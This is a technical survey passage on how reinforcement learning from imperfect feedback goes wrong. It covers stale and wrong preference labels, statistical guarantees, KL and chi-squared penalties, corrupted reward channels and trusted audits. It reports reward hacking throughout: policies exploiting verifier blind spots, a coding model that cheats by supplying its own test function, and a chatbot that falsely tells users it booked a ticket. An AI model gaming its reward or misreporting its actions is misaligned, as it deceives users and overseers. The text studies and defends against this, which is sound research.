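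### Experiments with fresh preferences

In 2019, Ziegler and colleagues compared online and offline labelling for language models. In the online version, they refitted the reward model 19 times during training. With 60,000 labels in each version, people preferred the online policy's summaries in 64% of comparisons on one dataset and 65% on the other. (The paper's introduction gives 71% for the first.) On two simpler tasks, writing in a cheerful or vividly descriptive style, online labels made almost no difference.

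Ziegler and colleagues also found a problem that fresh labels did not fix. The online policy mostly summarised by copying whole sentences, 71% of the time on one dataset and 98% on the other. Labellers preferred its summaries to human-written ones in 96% and 84% of comparisons. Copying did make the summaries accurate, but the researchers suspected that some labellers were checking for copied sentences as a shortcut instead of judging the whole summary. If so, each new batch of labels would have rewarded copying again. Online labelling also made quality control harder, so the researchers often discovered only after training that label quality had declined. They recommended labelling in separate batches instead.

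*D2PO* (Singhal, Lambert and colleagues, 2024) later tested whether a reward model trained on old labels stays accurate as the policy changes. The experiments used several tasks with a known reward, such as including as many words from a list as possible. The reward model was trained on 50,000 preferences between outputs, all collected before policy training. On most tasks, its accuracy on the policy's outputs declined as the policy changed, at times to about 50%, which is no better than guessing.

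In D2PO, new preferences update the reward model during training, and the reward model then labels many more outputs for the policy to learn from. The reward model's accuracy held up and sometimes improved, with far fewer than 50,000 true labels. On the word-list task, D2PO needed 100 new labels to reach a reward that took 300 when the policy learned from the true labels alone. The advantage was less clear on arithmetic. In a more realistic chat experiment, updating the reward model helped less, and results on a separate chat benchmark showed no consistent pattern.

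Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran four rounds of RLHF, adding preferences on 1,000 prompts in each round. A reward model with 7 billion parameters supplied the labels and served as the true reward. In the first round, the true reward fell below zero once the policy had moved far enough from the original model. When they restarted the policy from the original model each round, the true reward stayed positive by the fourth round, even when the policy had moved far from that model.

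Part of this gain came from having more labels. But when the researchers kept the reward model's dataset the same size, the results were still better than in the first round, so the newer outputs also helped. Combining all the labels worked best. Most of the improvement came in the first three rounds, and some overoptimisation remained after the fourth.

Better reward models did not reliably fix a policy that had already gone wrong. When training continued from the previous round's policy, the average true reward stayed at or below zero in the third and fourth rounds. Restarting from the original model was safer but discarded what the policy had learned.

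The experiments with known rewards, and those by Wolf and colleagues, use labels that are correct by construction, so they show how well fresh labels keep a reward model current when the supervisor makes no mistakes. *CroCo* (2026), a study of preference training across languages, used an existing reward model as the supervisor, which could make mistakes. It applied DPO offline, with preferences collected beforehand, and online, with the same reward model scoring the policy's new outputs. The offline version's score rose to about 0.6 above the baseline and stayed there, while the online version's score stayed within 0.2 of the baseline.

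The researchers think this happened because online training let the policy exploit features that the reward model overrated. Their explanation fits the theory, but the comparison doesn't prove it, since other factors may also have affected the result. For example, computing limits held the online version to 16 responses per prompt.

On balance, researchers still favour online collection. *Provably Mitigating Corruption, Overoptimization, and Verbosity Simultaneously in Offline and Online RLHF/DPO* (2025) cites several studies in which online collection improved both coverage and the final policy but required more computation. *Large Language Model Post-Training* (2026), a survey, points out that online preferences can expose ranking mistakes that fixed comparisons miss, but only among outputs that the policy generates.

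### Stale labels and wrong labels

Let $\hat r(y)$ be the reward model's estimate of the chance that the supervisor approves output $y$, $a(y)$ the actual chance, and $r^*(y)$ the true reward, which is 1 for a correct output and 0 for a wrong one. The reward model's total error is

$$\hat r(y)-r^*(y)=\big[\hat r(y)-a(y)\big]+\big[a(y)-r^*(y)\big]$$

Stale labels can make the first bracket large on new outputs, because the reward model has to extrapolate the supervisor's judgments to them. Fresh labels reduce this error. The second bracket is the supervisor's own error, and refitting the reward model can't change it because it doesn't contain $\hat r$.

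At $\lambda=40$ in the worked example, about 478 of 1,000 outputs are correct and 522 are convincing mistakes. Suppose first that the supervisor would reject 90% of these mistakes, but a stale reward model had scored them as fully approved. When giving fresh labels, the supervisor would reject about 470 of the mistakes. The refitted reward model would then score them much lower, and a policy retrained from the original model would become almost 100% accurate.

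The supervisor in the worked example approves all 522 mistakes. Even a million fresh labels from this supervisor would only confirm the reward model's scores, so the next policy would make the same mistakes.

Comparing the reward model with fresh labels reveals only the first problem. To find the second, a developer needs a more reliable check of the same outputs, such as a review by experts with more time.

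Fresh labels may also be less accurate than the old ones. In the programming experiment by Wen and colleagues, people approved a larger share of the model's wrong programs after it was trained than before. Labels on the later programs would have given a reward model more information about how people judged the current policy, but would have included more false approvals.

A stale reward model can even, by accident, produce a more accurate policy than one trained on fresh labels. If it had seen too few convincing mistakes to distinguish them from other wrong outputs, it might score all wrong outputs 0.1. A policy trained against it at $\lambda=40$ would then be almost 100% accurate. If the reward model learned from fresh labels that the supervisor always approves convincing mistakes, accuracy would fall to 48%. A developer can't count on this, since a stale reward model could just as easily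 overrate mistakes that the supervisor would have caught.

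## Which guarantees still hold, and what do they cost?

A policy's outputs depend on earlier labels, so they are not independent draws. Even so, several classical statistical guarantees still hold almost unchanged. Most of them concern the labels, however, and connecting the labels to the truth requires a further assumption.

### Labels on chosen outputs still average out

Suppose a supervisor labels outputs $y_1,\dots,y_n$ one at a time, and the policy can use all the earlier labels when it writes the next output. Let $r_t$ be 1 for an approval and 0 for a rejection. Given $y_t$, the expected label is $a(y_t)$, so the difference $r_t-a(y_t)$ is zero on average, whatever happened before. A running total of such differences is called a martingale. A gambler's total winnings from fair bets are another example, since using earlier results to choose each bet doesn't change the expected profit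 of zero.

The Azuma–Hoeffding inequality limits how far such a total can stray:

$$\Pr\left(\left|\frac1n\sum_{t=1}^n r_t-\frac1n\sum_{t=1}^n a(y_t)\right|\ge\varepsilon\right)\le 2e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}$$

With 10,000 labels, there is a 95% chance that the observed approval rate is within 1.4 percentage points of the average acceptance probability, no matter how the policy chose its outputs. The bound for independent labels is the same.

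If the supervisor's errors are random, the accuracy can also be calculated from the approval rate. The acceptance function is then $\text{FPR}+J\,r^*(y)$, where $r^*(y)$ is the true reward, so subtracting the FPR from the approval rate and dividing by $J$ gives the accuracy. Dividing by $J$ widens the margin of error, from 1.4 points to 1.9 when $J$ is 0.7. No such formula exists for systematic errors. At $\lambda=40$ in the worked example, the approval rate of 10,000 outputs would almost certainly be close to 95%, even though only 48% of them were correct.

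The inequality covers all $n$ labels together and requires $n$ to be fixed in advance, so it doesn't apply to the averages for single answers that Nie and colleagues studied, where $n$ depends on the labels. A simple remedy is to divide the permitted failure probability among all possible values of $n$. At 1,000 labels, a crude version widens the margin from 4.3 to 9.4 percentage points. In the lock-in example, the correct answer had only one label, a rejection. A valid interval based on one label runs from 0% to 100%, so the mistake was to treat the average of 0% as reliable.

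*Not All Mislabels Are Equal* (2026) audits labels using confidence sequences, a more refined form of these intervals that lets an auditor stop as soon as the result is precise enough. The method treats expert labels as correct, and the paper leaves error patterns that change over time to future work.

### Regret bounds hold for any sequence of inputs

Online learning theory needs no assumption about where the inputs come from. In each of $T$ rounds, an input arrives, the learner predicts its label and then sees the label. The learner's regret is the number of mistakes it makes beyond those of the best fixed rule in hindsight. One standard algorithm picks among $N$ rules at random and cuts a rule's weight each time the rule is wrong. Its expected regret satisfies

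$$\text{regret}\le\sqrt{\frac{T\ln N}{2}}$$

even if an adversary chooses the inputs and labels after watching the learner's earlier predictions. With the customs official's 1,000 candidate rules and 10,000 travellers, that is at most 186 extra mistakes, or about 1.9 per 100 travellers.

A "mistake" here is a disagreement with the label. If every label flips independently with probability $\eta$, dividing the bound by $1-2\eta$ gives a bound on true mistakes, which for $\eta=0.4$ is about 9.3 per 100. If the errors are systematic, a learner can have zero regret by perfectly predicting what the supervisor will approve, even when the supervisor approves a convincing mistake. The comparison also covers only the inputs the learner received, so a reward model can have low regret on a stream of bad outputs that a better policy would never have produced.

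The guarantee weakens sharply when the learner sees a label only for the output it chose. The standard bound for $N$ possible outputs over $T$ rounds is $\sqrt{2TN\ln N}$. With 1,000 outputs and 10,000 rounds, this exceeds the number of rounds, so it guarantees nothing. After a million rounds, it allows about 12 mistakes per 100. To do better, a learner has to assume that similar outputs receive similar scores.

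### Pessimism needs data that cover a good policy

*Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2023) assumes that an output's reward is a weighted sum of $d$ known features and that preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model. Maximum likelihood then estimates the weights well in the directions that the data cover. But choosing the output with the highest estimated reward can still fail. In one problem the paper constructs, with four possible outputs, this choice falls short of the best output by at least 0.1 in expected reward, however many comparisons are used.

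Outputs with few labels cause the problem. Suppose answer A has 10,000 labels, 80% of them approvals, and answer B has one label, also an approval. B's estimated approval rate is 100%, so a method that picks the answer with the highest estimate picks B. Adding labels on A doesn't help. Pessimistic learning compares the lowest approval rates that are plausible given the data. By the inequality above, these are 78.6% for A and 0% for B, so it picks A.

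In Zhu and colleagues' version, the method builds a set $\hat\Theta$ of weights consistent with the data and chooses

$$\hat\pi=\arg\max_\pi\ \min_{\theta\in\hat\Theta}\ \mathbb E_\pi[r_\theta]$$

Up to a constant, its shortfall compared with the best policy is at most

$$\Lambda\sqrt{\frac{d+\log(1/\delta)}{n}}$$

where $n$ is the number of comparisons and $\delta$ the permitted failure probability. $\Lambda$ is large if the features of the best policy's outputs seldom vary in the labelled pairs. Doubling $\Lambda$ quadruples the number of comparisons needed, and Zhu and colleagues prove that no method can avoid this dependence in the worst case. If the best policy is poorly covered, the same guarantee holds relative to any policy that the data cover better. Pessimism therefore gives up on outputs that may be excellent but have hardly any labels.

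When labelling can continue, the same calculation shows where new labels are most useful. Zhu and colleagues suggest comparing outputs that differ in features the earlier comparisons covered poorly. Pessimistic methods do nearly the opposite, avoiding such outputs because no new labels can be collected for them.

Pessimism protects against errors caused by too few labels, but it can make systematic errors worse when labels are plentiful. Suppose the worked example's supervisor labels 10,000 of the starting policy's outputs, of which about 5,000 are correct and 100 are convincingly wrong. If the learner treats each group as one option, the lowest plausible approval rates are 88% for correct outputs and 86% for convincing mistakes, so it chooses correct outputs. With 100,000 labels, these rates rise to 89% and 96%, so it chooses the convincing mistakes.

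### What a limit on KL divergence allows

Developers usually approximate pessimism by keeping the policy close to its starting point. Pinsker's inequality shows how much protection a limit on the KL divergence gives. For any set $A$ of outputs, such as the wrong ones that the supervisor approves,

$$\pi(A)\le\pi_0(A)+\sqrt{\tfrac12\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)}$$

This holds whatever the reward model or the supervisor gets wrong. For rare errors, an exact calculation gives a lower limit: the largest $q$ for which

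$$q\ln\frac{q}{\pi_0(A)}+(1-q)\ln\frac{1-q}{1-\pi_0(A)}\le\mathrm{KL}$$

The table applies both guarantees to the worked example, where 1% of the starting policy's outputs are convincingly wrong. The last column gives the highest accuracy that a policy starting at 50% could reach with the same KL divergence.

| KL divergence | Convincing mistakes, Pinsker limit | Convincing mistakes, exact limit | Highest possible accuracy |
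|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 11% | 3.6% | 60% |
| 0.041 | 15% | 5% | 64% |
| 0.5 | 51% | 22% | 95% |
| 2 | 100% | 58% | 100% |

Guaranteeing that convincing mistakes stay below 5% therefore limits accuracy to 64%, which rules out most of the possible improvement. Training may produce far fewer convincing mistakes than the limit allows. When accuracy peaks in the worked example, the KL divergence is about 0.65, and convincing mistakes make up 3.7% of outputs, while the exact limit would allow 26%. But at $\lambda=40$ the KL divergence is still only about 2, and they make up 52%, close to the limit. If a developer limits only the average KL divergence over many prompts, the divergence on a few of them can also be much larger.

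Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, argue that the KL penalty is too weak because it allows enormous density ratios. If rewards range from 0 to 1, the best policy under a KL penalty can make an output up to $e^\lambda$ times as likely as before. They add a penalty based on the $\chi^2$-divergence, which grows with

$$C^\pi=\mathbb E_\pi\left[\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}\right]$$

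and lowers the limit to roughly $1+\lambda$. At $\lambda=40$, that is 41 instead of about $2\times10^{17}$.

$C^\pi$ measures how well accuracy on the old outputs carries over to the new ones. If $e(y)$ is the reward model's error on an output, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

$$\mathbb E_\pi[e]\le\sqrt{C^\pi\;\mathbb E_{\pi_0}[e^2]}$$

Ackermann and colleagues' bound depends on the largest density ratio, whereas $C^\pi$ is an average. For a reward model that misjudges only the convincing mistakes, this formula gives an upper bound of 52.6% on the error rate at $\lambda=40$, and the actual rate is 52.2%.

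Huang and colleagues turn this into a one-line change to DPO, replacing $\log z$, where $z$ is the density ratio, with $z+\log z$. They prove that the number of preferences needed to come within $\varepsilon$ of a good policy grows with $C/\varepsilon^2$, where $C$ is that policy's own coverage. For ordinary DPO, the number can depend on the worst-covered policy the model could represent. So overoptimisation comes partly from the algorithm's poor use of the data, not only from a lack of data.

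The guarantee assumes that the model can represent the best penalised policy and that preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model. Huang and colleagues prove that without the Bradley–Terry assumption, no method can achieve a guarantee that depends only on the coverage of one good policy. The bound on the policy's shortfall has a factor of $e^{2R}$, where $R$ is the range of rewards. With a range of 3, the factor is about 400, which multiplies the number of preferences needed to reach a given bound by about 160,000. The best strength for the penalty depends on quantities that the developer doesn't know.

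A $\chi^2$ penalty also slows the exploitation of a supervisor's systematic errors, although the theorem doesn't cover them. In the worked example, a pure $\chi^2$ penalty gives 96% accuracy at $\lambda=40$, compared with 48% under the KL penalty, partly because the $\chi^2$ penalty is stronger at the same $\lambda$. With the best $\lambda$ for each, accuracy is 97.8% under the $\chi^2$ penalty and 95.8% under the KL penalty. At $\lambda=400$, accuracy under the $\chi^2$ penalty falls to 78%.

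### When the reward itself may be wrong

In *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017) study an agent that observes a reward in each state it visits, which may differ from the true reward. They prove that if any true reward and any corruption are possible, every agent's worst-case regret is at least half that of the worst possible agent, so no agent can do well in every case.

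The proof pairs each possible world with another in which a state with true reward $r$ has true reward $1-r$ instead. The corruption also differs, so that the observed rewards are identical and the agent behaves the same way in both worlds. Its true rewards in the two worlds add up to 1 per step, so a higher reward in one means an equally lower reward in the other. One example in the paper is a household robot whose reward sensor shows the maximum whenever it stands in the shower. From the observed rewards alone, the robot can't tell whether showering is worthless or its reward for every other activity is wrong.

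Assuming that corruption is rare doesn't solve the problem. Everitt and colleagues construct cases with at most two corrupt states, where most states have high true rewards and the agent can stay in any state. With 100 states that might be corrupt, an agent that maximises the observed reward can still have an average regret of 0.99 out of a possible 1. An agent that treats observed rewards only as evidence about the true ones can do just as badly, because it eventually settles on the state that looks best, which may be corrupt.

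The agents fail because they learn a state's reward only by being in that state. If a state inflates its own reward, no other observation contradicts it. Suppose there are two states, each with a true reward of 0 or 1, and at most one is corrupt. The agent observes 0 in the first and 1 in the second. The true rewards could be 0 and 1, both 0, or both 1. Now suppose the agent can learn about both states from either one, and in each it observes 0 for the first state and 1 for the second. Any other pair of true rewards would require both states to be corrupt, so the true rewards must be 0 and 1.

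Everitt and colleagues call this decoupled feedback. When at most $q$ states are corrupt, the agent can learn every true reward if it can get feedback about each state either from a state known to be safe or from more than $2q$ states, which is enough for a majority vote to always be right. The proof guarantees that learning takes finite time, but its limit can be huge. For 100 states, four actions and at most five expected steps between any two states, the limit is about $2\times10^{13}$ steps.

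*Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (2020) builds this idea into the training algorithm. The agent draws two actions independently, carries out one and gets feedback on the other. If the action it carries out interferes with the feedback, the agent gets no systematic credit for that action. Language models can also interfere with their feedback. In the simulation by Williams and colleagues, a chatbot falsely told users that it had booked a ticket. Feedback based on the seller's records wouldn't depend on what the chatbot told the user.

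Decoupling helps when the error depends on where the feedback comes from. The supervisor in the worked example approves a convincing mistake in any setting, so asking again from a different one doesn't correct the error. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that handling a supervisor's misjudgements probably requires different assumptions.

If no independent feedback is available, one suggested approach is quantilisation, where the agent chooses at random among all states whose observed reward exceeds a threshold. If at most 0.1% of states are corrupt and high true rewards are common, the average regret is at most about 0.06. In the worked example, choosing at random from the 51% of the starting policy's outputs with the highest acceptance probability would give 98% correct outputs, while choosing from the top 1% would give none. The drawback is that the agent does not aim for the highest scores,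 even when they are real.

Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, prove a similar impossibility result for language models. They assume a verifier that approves every correct output and some wrong ones. The full training record, with every output, label and gradient, has the same distribution whether or not some approved outputs are wrong. A monitor that uses only this record would therefore raise the alarm equally often in both cases. No automatic correction based on the record can guarantee fewer approved mistakes without risking a loss of correct outputs. This includes a KL penalty, which uses only the policy and the verifier. The result allows for any pattern of errors among approved outputs. It therefore doesn't apply when someone can recognise some of the mistakes, because that person supplies information about correctness that the proof excludes.

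### How many trusted labels does it take?

In the worked example, a small share of trusted labels is enough. Suppose a perfectly reliable reviewer replaces the supervisor on a random share $\rho$ of outputs. Convincing mistakes are then approved with probability $1-\rho$ and correct outputs with probability $0.9+0.1\rho$, so correct outputs are approved more often once $\rho$ exceeds 1/11, or about 9%. At $\lambda=40$, accuracy is 48% with no trusted labels, 89% with 5% and almost 99% with 10%.

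Egashira and colleagues found that real training can require many more trusted labels than the tilted model implies. In their arithmetic experiments, they alternated the flawed verifier with a trusted one that was always right. When the flawed verifier alone made training plateau, using the trusted verifier on every tenth step, or for about 12,800 of the 128,000 labels in a full run, mostly meant that learning was delayed instead of stalled. When the flawed verifier caused a collapse, sparse use of the trusted one only slowed the collapse slightly. Preventing it took the trusted verifier on every second step, or 64,000 labels. In the tilted model, any share of trusted labels above zero would eventually have favoured correct answers.

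In most cases the policy kept producing the trigger but learned to combine it with correct reasoning, and the flawed verifier's false positive rate still rose to 100%. Once the flawed verifier approved everything, the training steps that used it carried no information, and the policy learned only from the steps that used the trusted verifier. The flawed verifier remained just as easy to exploit, so removing the trusted one later would be risky.

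Moya and colleagues used audits more selectively. The task was to replace a sequence of digits according to given rules, but the verifier checked only the last two digits. Each prompt included a hint with the right ending and a wrong beginning, so copying the hint earned full reward. After ordinary GRPO, the verifier approved 99.4% of a small model's outputs, but only 2.2% were correct. The researchers then audited some approved outputs and added a correction to make the detected mistakes less likely. They removed any part of the correction that would change the overall approval rate, so that probability taken from approved mistakes would go to correct outputs. Accuracy was 97.2% when they audited every approved output and 95.2% when they audited a quarter. Their theorem assumes that the audits cover every kind of mistake the policy makes, which was easier here because the hints encouraged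 one particular mistake.

Which outputs are audited can matter more than how many. In *Audit Where Hacks Pay*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model on programming problems. The model could cheat by supplying its own test function, which the grader would run. About a quarter of its outputs already did this when the experiment began. The full test suite served as the trusted check and could be used on up to 33% of approved outputs.

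GRPO rewards a cheating output most when few others in its group are approved. In a group of 16, an approved output's normalised score is 15 times as high when it is the only one approved as when 15 are approved. Li and colleagues therefore audited the groups with the fewest approvals first, and cheating fell to near zero within about ten steps in all three runs. When they audited groups in random order, 36% to 52% of outputs still cheated late in training, and the random audits used about twice as many trusted labels.

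Detected cheats also had to score lower than ordinary failures. An approved program earned 3.5 and an ordinary failure 0.5. If all the approved outputs in a group are cheats and an audit lowers their reward to 0.5, every output has the same reward and the policy learns nothing from the group. When detected cheats earned 0.5, auditing the groups with the fewest approvals worked no better than auditing random ones. GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, so in such a group any reward below 0.5 discourages cheating as strongly as 3.5 would have encouraged it. Li and colleagues mostly used −2.5, but −0.25 also suppressed cheating in a single run.

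On a second task, an arithmetic puzzle, Li and colleagues compared their method with two corrections designed to match a full audit on average. These also reduced cheating, but accuracy on new problems was 6 to 12 points lower. Auditing every approved output gave about the same accuracy as their method, which used 28% as many trusted labels. They conclude that the randomness of the corrections lowered accuracy. An unbiased correction, which classical theory favours, can therefore be a poor choice if it makes individual updates too noisy.

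Anyone repairing the verifier also has to choose which errors to target. *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) trained a small model on single-digit multiplication, where the researchers could compute the probability of every possible answer at each step. Two repairs that removed the same number of verifier errors led to final accuracies up to 38 points apart. Gupta and Joshi found that researchers have tested most remedies against only one kind of error, so a remedy that worked in one of these experiments may not work with a different verifier.

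A trusted check also has to catch the mistakes that the supervisor misses. If the reviewer in the worked example misses half of the convincing mistakes, they need to label 17% of outputs instead of 9%. If the reviewer misses all of them, convincing mistakes keep their advantage unless the reviewer replaces all of the supervisor's labels.
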